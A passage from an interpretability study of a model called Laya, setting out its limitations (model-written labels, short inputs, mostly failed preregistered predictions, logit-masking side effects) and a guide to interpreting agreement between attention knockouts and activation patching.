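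One language model wrote and labelled all the questions. An independent model agreed with 94 to 99% of the labels. The inputs were short, averaging 101 tokens, so even the encoder layers with a limited attention window could cover most of each one. Information might take different routes in longer texts.

The study repeated the main knockout on five versions of Laya and found similar layers each time, but all five share one architecture. The fine-tuned version in the tables had also seen all four sets of options in training, so the test questions were not entirely new to it. Two other versions had not seen failures or sentiments, and the names mattered most in layers 14 to 17 in those versions too.

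Nine of the 12 predictions that the study recorded in advance and could score were wrong. These included predictions that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network and that a few heads would do most of this reading. One of the three correct predictions was that restoring the markers would become effective between layers 10 and 16. The failures don't undermine the measured effects, but they mean that the account of how Laya reads names was largely developed after the results were known.

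The knockouts used logit masking, which increases the remaining attention weights. Averaged over heads and layers, the markers gave only about 8% of their attention to the blocked name and colon tokens, so most of the remaining weights probably grew little. In the head that gave 74.8% to the names, however, they would have grown about fourfold. Repeating the cut with weight zeroing would test whether this growth contributed to the effect.

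### When knockout and patching agree or disagree

If a knockout and another method point to the same route, that is evidence for the route, but both methods usually change only one part of the model at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that such single changes can miss an interaction between two components. They tested this by changing two connected heads in GPT-2 small together. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size, so the single-head result still held in that case.

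If a knockout causes a drop but patching restores nothing, the value may have been patched in at the wrong layer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a value patched in at layer 33 disappeared in later layers, while about half of the effect survived with patching from layer 36. The answer may also depend on a second route that the patch left corrupted, or the blocked tokens may supply the same information in both runs.

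If patching restores the answer but a knockout has no effect, the model probably has another route or a backup. The patch could also create an effect that doesn't occur in a normal run. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes earlier work in which patching part of a state activated a dormant pathway. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute this account.

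| Result | Likely explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout and patching agree | The route carries information that the answer needs | Patch only the keys and values on that route, with donors that differ in one respect at a time, then change two sites together |
| Knockout causes a drop, patching restores nothing | The answer needs several routes; the patch came too early or too late; the route supplies a constant; masking disturbed the model | Patch at every layer and restore both routes together; replace the blocked values with an average or with values from another input |
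| Knockout does nothing, patching restores the answer | Another route holds the same information; later layers compensate; the cut covered too few layers; the patch activated an unused pathway | Block both routes together over more layers; hold later components at their intact values; use inputs that conflict |
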